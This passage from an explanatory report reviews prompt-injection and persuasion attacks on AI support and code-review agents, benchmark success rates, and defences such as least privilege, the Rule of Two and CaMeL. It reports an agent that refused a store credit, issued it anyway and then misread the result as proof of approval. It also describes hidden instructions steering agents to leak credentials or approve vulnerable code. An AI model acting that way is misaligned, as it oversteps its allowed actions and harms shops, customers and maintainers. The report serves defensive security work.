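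Failure rates varied widely between scenarios. Across the six models, no attack caused a failure when the customer wanted a stranger to collect an order or wanted to return a final-sale item. The failure rate was 92.6 percent when the customer wanted to change the contact used for account recovery. That request is close to the one behind the Instagram takeovers, but the rate also counts cases where the agent failed to carry out a permitted request, so it does not measure how often a thief would have got the account. The overall average is also uncertain because there were only 17 scenarios. Hashemi Rad and colleagues put it at 39.3 percent for all failures, with a 95 percent interval from 24.3 to 54.8 percent.

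In one conversation, DeepSeek-V3.2 twice refused to issue a $129.99 store credit because the account had no prior approval. It then called the credit tool anyway, reasoning that the software would reject the call if the approval was missing. The tool had no such check, so the credit went to the address the customer had supplied, and the agent took this as proof that an approval existed. Claude Opus 4.8 refused the same request throughout a conversation with fifteen customer messages, then completed a permitted refund.

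The measured rate also depends on how well the customer prepares. When the simulated customer had a goal but no prepared story or tactics, the average failure rate was 20.5 percent, about half the rate for the full attack. It rose to 56.3 percent when the customer first had the agent complete an unrelated, legitimate task in the same conversation. The researchers attribute the increase to trust built up by the first task. Conversations of similar length without that task did not have a higher failure rate, and sending two of the agents the whole policy again before the attack did not help, which rules out some other explanations. But these figures, too, include permitted requests that the agents left undone, so fraud may not have succeeded that much more often.

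An earlier test gave the attacker more information. It was based on τ-bench, a standard test that mainly measures whether an agent with working tools and a written policy can do its job when talking to a simulated customer. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) replaced the honest customers with ones seeking refunds or cancellations they were not entitled to. Their attacking system, CRAFT, plans its persuasion around the company's policy. It worked better than general-purpose tricks for getting around a model's rules, emotional manipulation or coercion. A real fraudster would probably know less than this attacker but more than the one in the later test, because shops publish their return policies but not their internal staff rules.

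### Injection results in system cards and competitions

A system card is an AI company's report on a new model and its safety tests. Several recent cards include results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and runs competitions in which people try to make agents follow hidden instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a test with 1,810 attacks selected from competition rounds up to April 2026. The attacks targeted agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer, and their goals included data theft and unauthorised payments. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

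The contestants wrote these attacks months before Astra's release in September, so the result shows how well Astra resists existing attacks. It is weaker evidence of how well Astra would resist an attacker who studies its answers and adjusts. The version of Astra that OpenAI tested also had safeguards enabled, which may account for part of the improvement.

Astra did better in OpenAI's internal test, where it withstood 99.79 percent of indirect injections, compared with 96.23 percent for Sol. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it also uses to train its models to resist injection. Astra may have become especially good at resisting GPT-Red, so Gray Swan's attacks are the better test.

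Anthropic released similar Gray Swan results with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes an attack success rate of 2.0 percent within 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. The rate for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, was 16.5 percent.

The scores of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 and 8.5 percent for Astra don't establish that Opus 5 resists injection better, because they come from different tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0 percent in Anthropic's card and 27.0 percent in OpenAI's, so the tests must have differed in their attacks or settings. That 7-point difference is larger than the 6.5-point gap between Opus 5 and Astra.

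The kind of work an agent does can matter more than the model's version. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt had a 17.8 percent chance of succeeding, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 percent.

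VentureBeat reports that 7.03 percent of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded in a coding environment before Anthropic added safeguards. The attacker was Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks. The newer model has the worse figure for coding. It may have become easier to steer, or it may have faced a stronger attacker or a less restricted environment. The two rates alone don't show which.

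Anthropic also hired professional testers to attack its browser agent in 129 web environments that it had kept out of training. Opus 4.8 was far more vulnerable there than in coding until safeguards were added. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. This is a marked improvement, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent. The result also applies only to Anthropic's own software, so a company that connects Opus 5 to its own support desk cannot assume the same protection.

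| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 7.03% on one attempt | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic's card | 0.5% on one attempt, 5.5% within 15 | Schneier |
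| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic's card | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic's card | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, OpenAI's card | 27.0% within 15 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, OpenAI's card | 8.5% within 15 | OpenAI |

Newer models usually resist better when the test stays the same, but progress is uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5, which had an attack success rate of 20.8 percent in Anthropic's card. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, in which the attacker tried and combined many known techniques, attacks succeeded 13.8 percent of the time against both Claude Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, without safeguards. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 ranked between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on coding and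 computer-use tests. A company that switches to a newer model should therefore repeat its own tests.

Most of these results concern indirect injection. Models do better against direct attempts to override the operator's instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes this pattern for GPT-5.6, and Astra withstood 99.99 percent of such attempts in OpenAI's internal test. This offers little reassurance for a support desk, because GPT-5.6 Sol still took a forbidden action in 12.4 percent of the attacks in the simulated shop, where the customers told plausible stories and negotiated, as a genuine customer with an unusual problem might.

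Attacks can also cause AI code reviewers to give the wrong verdict. In experiments published in 2026, both Alexopoulos and colleagues, and Gong, Zhang and colleagues (*Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*), got AI code reviewers to approve changes containing known vulnerabilities. The success rates varied widely with the setup.

### What repeated attempts add up to

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1 percent success rate, from a test with an adaptive attacker, as a meaningful risk. Even a low rate matters because an attacker can usually try again.

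If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1 percent success rate, 100 attempts give a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, and 69 attempts give an even chance. Sending a support desk 69 messages costs almost nothing if a program writes them.

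Real attempts are rarely independent. In a Gray Swan test from late 2025, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent. Some rival models in the same test had rates as high as 92 percent.

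Putting the average success rate into the formula overestimates the risk from repeated attempts whenever the chance of success differs between targets, and some tasks here are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, one agent in 100 obeys every attack and the other 99 obey none. A single attempt on a randomly chosen agent then has a 1 percent chance of success, and so does a series of 100 attempts on that agent, because repeating the attack doesn't change how it responds. Real agents lie somewhere between this case and full independence between attempts.

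A low average success rate does not mean that a particular company's agent is safe. Khan's attack on Cline's triage bot also targeted Opus 4.5, and it worked in every attempt on his copy of the repository. Cline could not have predicted this from the benchmark's 4.7 percent, which was an average over many tasks rather than a measure of Cline's own combination of prompt and tools.

Attackers who learn from their failures, however, raise the risk. Each refusal may reveal what the agent checks, so the tenth attempt can have a better chance than the first. A test that replays a fixed set of attacks does not measure this effect. Shade and the simulated customers in the shop do adapt, so those tests are more realistic, but a person with weeks to spare and money at stake may be more inventive than either.

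An attacker's attempts are also hard to count. Anyone can copy a public repository with its workflow file and rehearse there, as Khan did, so the project's logs may show only the attempt that works. A company's support agent is harder to copy because its instructions and tools are private, so the attacker has to practise on the real one. There, the company can notice a customer who makes the same forbidden request in forty chats.

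### Why test rates do not predict losses

A benchmark counts an attack as successful whenever the agent does the wrong thing, but the harm depends on what the agent is permitted to do. A 6 percent success rate can therefore be a nuisance at one company and a serious danger at another. DeepSeek was able to issue the store credit because the simulated tool did not check for an approval. At a shop whose refund software makes that check, the same mistake would have produced an error message and no loss. Where the agent can also change login details, a customer could lose their account to a single successful attack.

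Some of the simplifications make the tests easier for the agent than real work. Hashemi Rad and colleagues made sure that their policy explicitly prohibited everything the attackers wanted. Real policies have gaps, so an agent can follow them and still give an attacker what they want. The simulated tools and database were also trustworthy, whereas De Ceukelaire found support software that attributed a customer's words to staff. An agent with a perfect score in the simulated shop could still pay a refund because of such a forged approval.

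Another difference is that every attack conversation in these tests has a hostile customer, while most people who contact a support desk are honest. Suppose a shop's agent handles 100,000 conversations a month, and one in 1,000 is an attempt at fraud. If 6 percent of those 100 attempts succeed, the shop has six losses a month. That estimate holds only if the attackers work separately, because people who copy a method that already works succeed more than 6 percent of the time. Instructions for taking over Instagram accounts, for example, spread through Telegram channels.

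Attackers also choose targets by what they can gain, which benchmarks don't reflect. Few people would spend a week trying to get a $20 refund, but a token that lets an attacker publish software to thousands of computers may be worth months of work.

These rates also don't cover attacks that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as the Instagram takeovers and Amiet's demonstration at CodeRabbit. Even a model that resisted every injection in every benchmark would not have prevented either.

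## What limits the damage

The most dependable protections against these attacks are in the ordinary software around the model, and David C advises developers to concentrate on them. He passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a customer's email, for example, should be able to see that customer's orders but nobody else's.

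### Permission checks that ignore the conversation

A support desk can apply this rule by having the software add the account number from the login session to every tool call. The model cannot change that number, so an injection like the one in Tenable's test would return only the attacker's own record.

The software has to check the agent's permissions for every request. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical support agent whose permissions the company checks only at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling tool connected to the agent. Because the agent relies on stored approvals, the attacker can use sensitive account functions, then reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend using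 separate agents for different functions and strictly controlling what one agent hands to another.

OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A refund limit therefore belongs in the payment system. Checks placed this way would have stopped the Instagram takeovers and De Ceukelaire's forged refund approval.

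These checks don't show whether a permitted action makes sense. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and renews it. The supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to agree to a contract. To address this, a company can require new approval for any commitment outside the original task.

### Credentials that are hardly worth stealing

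An attacker who steals a credential can do whatever that credential permits. OpenAI recommends giving each task a token that records who requested the work and what it covers. The agent's software then exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action. A separate service keeps the long-lived secrets, so they never enter the model's prompt. Keeping these secrets separate matters because a short lifetime does not stop an attacker who can renew the credential, as the Drift attackers could.

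Stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate steps. OpenAI points out that a token may remain valid at another service after the task ends, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. Cline, for example, removed its triage bot but left the exposed npm token active.

A code review job can often do without valuable credentials. A project can split the work into two jobs:

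1. The first job runs the model, which reads the pull request and writes a review. It has a token that can only read the repository.
2. The second job is a conventional program that posts the review. It can comment on pull requests but cannot change code, and it never runs anything from the contributor.

An attacker who steers the model can still make the review misleading, but cannot obtain a token that allows code changes. The jobs must not share a cache with the release process. Cline's triage bot did share one. The first job needs a key to use the model. A small program outside the job's sandbox can add the key to each request, so neither the model nor the commands it runs can read the key.

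Maintainers can overlook credentials that an earlier step leaves on the runner. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a demonstration in which a workflow signed in to Google Cloud before it started Gemini, and the sign-in left behind a file containing a key. An ordinary-looking issue then led Gemini to print the file's contents in the job's log. Wiz says that models protect GitHub-managed secrets more carefully than credentials in such files, and recommends running AI agents in a separate workflow from any steps that create credential files.

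Agents that write code need more access than agents that review it, but they don't need permission to merge their own work. In OpenAI's example, a repository contains hidden instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. An agent may follow them and propose the change, but the repository's rules block the change and the agent has no permission to merge it.

### Where the output can go

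The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. The NCSC recommends blocking network connections by default where possible and allowing only those the agent needs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. An AI code reviewer might need to connect only to the code host and the model.

Even a short list of allowed destinations can let stolen data out, as it did in Guan's attack on Copilot and in ForcedLeak. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can put stolen data in a plausible message. The email tool therefore needs its own list of allowed recipients, such as the address on the verified account and a few named colleagues.

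Restricting what the agent can read is still necessary when a person approves its outgoing messages. OpenAI notes that the agent may already have read sensitive records by then, and that the data may leave by another permitted route.

### The Rule of Two and a refund agent

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, offers a simple test for deciding which permissions an agent can have together. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

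- **A:** It can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent must be supervised by a person or subject to another reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also covers changes to records and payments, so the rule applies even to attacks in which no data leaves the system.

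Consider a shop's agent that reads customers' emails, sees their order history and can pay refunds. It has all three properties, and the shop could remove any one of them:

| Property removed | What the shop changes | What customers or staff lose |
|---|---|---|
| A, untrustworthy input | Customers log in and choose an order and a reason from fixed lists; the agent no longer reads emails | Customers cannot explain an unusual problem in their own words |
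| B, sensitive access | The agent sees no orders and cannot reach the payment system | The agent can explain the refund policy but cannot handle a refund |
| C, changes and outside communication | The agent prepares a refund, but an employee pays it; replies go only to the customer's registered address | Customers wait for an employee |

The best permission to remove is the one to make payments. The agent can still read the email, find the order and prepare the case, which is most of the work. Hiding the order history instead would stop the agent from checking what the customer had bought, and it would not be enough to remove B, because the payment system is itself sensitive.

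The shop can recover much of the lost speed with a conventional refund program. The program issues a refund without an employee if the customer has logged in and confirmed the request, the order is within the return period and has not been refunded before, and the amount is less than $100 and no more than the purchase price. It sends the money only to the original payment method. This program is the other reliable check that Meta's rule allows.

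Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests a month and an employee needs five minutes to approve each one, or about 83 hours in total. If 700 meet the program's conditions, employees spend 25 hours on the other 300. Customers with unusual cases, such as a closed bank account, still have to wait.

An attacker who completely controls the model can then get only a refund on their own order, within the shop's limits. Customers can still lie about whether a parcel arrived, but they could do that before the shop had an agent, and a limit on refunds per customer helps against it.

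The same test applies to AI code reviewers. On a public project, the reviewer reads strangers' text and posts comments, so it should have no access to secrets or private code. A reviewer that can read private repositories should either process only text from trusted authors or send its findings only to employees. Meta describes a similar internal coding agent that filters all its material by author.

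The properties are crude because each is either present or absent. An agent that can read every customer's orders is far more dangerous than one that can read a single customer's, but both have property B. Meta therefore presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. It also warns that the rule does not prevent lesser harms, such as false information in an answer.

Meta's own recovery tool had all three properties when attackers used it in the spring of 2026. It took requests from strangers, had access to account recovery and sent out reset links. The rule permits this combination only with a reliable check, and Meta's check did not work.

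### Plans that untrusted text cannot change

The Rule of Two removes a permission from the whole agent. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich published in 2025, lets an agent keep its tools but prevents untrusted text from choosing how to use them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads only the trusted request. It writes a plan as a short program that lists the tool calls and their order.
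2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns particular pieces of information, such as a name or an email address.
3. A conventional program carries out the plan. It labels every piece of information with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the company's policies and either allows or refuses the call.

In one example, an employee wants to send Bob a message about a meeting, and Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel. The privileged model writes a plan: read the channel, have the quarantined model find the address, and send the message. Someone who posts instructions in the channel cannot add a step to this plan. They could still post a false address for Bob, which separating the two models does not prevent. But the labels mark the address as coming from an untrusted source, and a policy can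 forbid sending messages to such addresses.

CaMeL would work well when an employee asks a CRM agent to summarise a new lead. Its plan would fetch only that lead, so instructions hidden in the web form could distort the summary but not collect other customers' details.

CaMeL is less suited to a chat with customers because it treats the user's request as trusted, and at a support desk the user may be the attacker. A company could have its own staff write fixed plans for common requests and use the quarantined model only to find the order number and the reason for the complaint. This would make the agent safer but more like an ordinary web form. CaMeL also cannot guarantee that an AI code reviewer reaches the right verdict, because the verdict is itself drawn from the contributor's text.

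The stronger protection requires developers to write policies for the tools, and a strict policy will sometimes block a legitimate task, for instance when Bob's correct address appears only in the channel. CaMeL also checks each policy only when the plan reaches the relevant tool call, so a long task may fail at its last step, after the company has paid for all the earlier ones.

Nikolaou and colleagues address this with an extension that checks the plan before anything runs. It turns the plan into a simplified map of every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as a payment without prior approval. If it finds one, it describes the problem to the privileged model, which can repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

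*Operationalizing CaMeL* objects that even the restricted Python used for the plans has features that make such analysis difficult and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. It still considers CaMeL well suited to companies that cannot retrain the model they use, because the protection works from outside the model.

### Filters and training against attackers who adapt

Most other defences try to make the model, or a second model that guards it, better at recognising attacks. They often do well in tests that use a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these defences against attackers who kept adjusting their wording to each defence. The researchers included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

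They used several methods. In one, a language model proposed attacks, a program scored the results, and the model produced new versions of the most successful ones. The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. Some of the 12 defences target requests for harmful information, but these were meant to stop prompt injection:

| Defence | How it is supposed to work | Success rate of the automated adaptive attack |
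|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text in the prompt to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter out text that resembles an attack | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters out text that resembles an attack | 71% |
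| MELON | Runs the model a second time with a different request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1 percent of the time against the first two defences and 2 percent against MetaSecAlign. The tests differed between defences, so the table does not show which is best.

Successful attacks often looked like ordinary office business. Some presented the harmful action as a step company policy required before the agent could finish the user's task. A filter strict enough to catch these attacks would also block many honest messages. This is a particular problem at a support desk, where customers constantly ask the agent to do things.

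The automated attacks had advantages that a real attacker might lack. They had plenty of computing power, and when attacking filters they saw the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a customer writing to a support desk doesn't. But the human participants had limited information and, as a group, still succeeded in every scenario. Nasr and colleagues conclude that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers but should be only one part of a defence.

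The study predates the models of 2026, some of which resist injection much better in tests (see "How often attacks succeed in tests"). One possible reason is a change in training. Nasr and colleagues report that in earlier research on image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks failed, while generating new attacks throughout training produced real improvement. OpenAI trains its models using its automated attacker, GPT-Red, which appears closer to the second approach. But OpenAI still calls instructions alone a weak defence in its August 2026 guide, and it advises against relying solely on a reviewing model to prevent actions that must never happen automatically.

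David C is also wary of products that claim to stop prompt injection, but he recommends marking outside text as data. This advice is consistent with the poor results for Spotlighting, because a measure can stop a casual attacker and still fail against a persistent one.

### What a person can catch

A human reviewer can stop an attack that has fooled the model, but only if the reviewer is not the attacker and can see what the agent is about to do. In the ServiceNow demonstration, the attacker was the reviewer. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service.

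Ayoub and De Ceukelaire conclude from their tests that human oversight does not make a system inherently safer. Even when approvers see the same message as the agent, they can become careless, and Meta cautions that users may blindly confirm a warning. An employee who approves hundreds of routine refunds a day will probably look less closely at each one. The refund program described above also reduces this risk, because employees have fewer cases to review and those cases are more unusual.

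Delaying an action gives people another chance to intervene. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies recommends making actions reversible where possible. For example, an account service could notify the old recovery address and wait a day before switching to a new one, so that the real owner could object. Reversibility doesn't help with stolen data, because nobody can reliably get it back.

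Staff can also look for attacks that have not yet succeeded. David C expects most attackers to need several attempts and recommends watching for failed tool calls, such as repeated requests for records the agent is not allowed to read. This works only if the software enforces permissions, because otherwise those requests succeed.

### What the vendors now provide

The vendors in the earlier cases have added protections at different points, and all of them leave something for the customer to do:

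| Vendor | Current protection | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Ordinary jobs started from forks get a read-only token and no secrets; privileged jobs refuse to fetch a fork's code by default | Issues and comments can start jobs that have secrets |
| Anthropic | By default, only accounts with write access can start claude-code-action; the commands Claude runs do not receive sensitive environment variables | Maintainers can let anyone start it, and credentials may remain in files |
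| Salesforce | Agentforce blocks untrusted web addresses in output and asks a person to confirm emails by default | The agent can still follow instructions in a lead |
| Microsoft | Copilot Studio tries to detect injected instructions | An attacker can reword them, and the agent may act despite a warning |

The defaults vary even among similar products. Claude-code-action, which more than 12,000 public workflows use, and OpenAI's codex-action have a built-in write-access check. Wiz found that five components lacked this check, including Google's run-gemini-cli and Anthropic's separate security reviewer. Maintainers who use those have to add the restriction to their own workflow. GitHub's ai-inference also lacked the check, but by default it cannot write files, run commands or push code, so an attacker gains less by steering it.

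The checks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's components had gaps when maintainers made exceptions for automated accounts (bots). If maintainers allowed all bots, an outsider's bot could pass the checks too. Anthropic's component also identified permitted bots by name alone, so an attacker could register a permitted name if it was available. After Wiz reported its findings, OpenAI let maintainers list permitted bots individually and stopped trusting GitHub's update bot, Dependabot, which outsiders could use to disguise their activity. Anthropic clarified its documentation, but maintainers still need to be careful with this setting.

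### Official advice and the business case

Official advice largely matches the researchers' advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC recommends a separate identity for each agent, short-lived credentials and the ability to halt an agent immediately. It tells companies to decide first how much independence an agent needs. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) summarises the choices as an agent that only makes suggestions, one that acts after a person approves each step, and one that acts alone. The NCSC plans to replace this interim advice with formal guidance, but Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* still cited the August version in November 2026.

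*Zero Trust Architecture*, a general standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires software to verify each request, even one from inside the company's network. OpenAI's guide builds on this standard and also cites NIST's newer AI Agent Standards Initiative. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software flaws, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications that use language models. It lists "excessive agency" as a separate risk and also publishes a top ten list of risks for AI agents.

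The strictest recommendations come from the joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. It recommends using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and says companies should consider simplifying or abolishing a repetitive process instead of using an agent. Read strictly, the first recommendation rules out most of the work that makes a support agent valuable, since customer records are sensitive and account recovery is risky.

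Companies have understandable reasons to let agents do more. An agent that only drafts answers still needs an employee for every case, and a customer locked out of an account over the weekend doesn't want to wait until Monday. Too much restriction can also reduce security. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult may push employees towards unsupervised tools. Meta acknowledges that its rule fits some popular uses poorly, such as agents that work in the background, because involving a person in their work is disruptive or ineffective.

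Strong controls can also make companies more willing to use agents. David Williams, chief executive of the security company FIOR, told Biometric Update that many companies cannot benefit from AI until they trust the controls on their agents. He sells such controls, so this is weak evidence of how many companies hold back for this reason.

The right balance depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. In the refund example, paying 700 requests automatically saves about 58 hours of work a month. At $30 an hour, that is $1,750, enough to cover 17 extra fraudulent refunds at the $100 limit. The shop can compare this with its actual losses and adjust the limit. The harm from a mistaken account recovery has no comparable limit, because a thief who gets into an account can read years of private messages or lock the owner out. A company can therefore reasonably let software pay small refunds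 while requiring much stronger proof, and sometimes a long wait, before anyone can change a recovery address.
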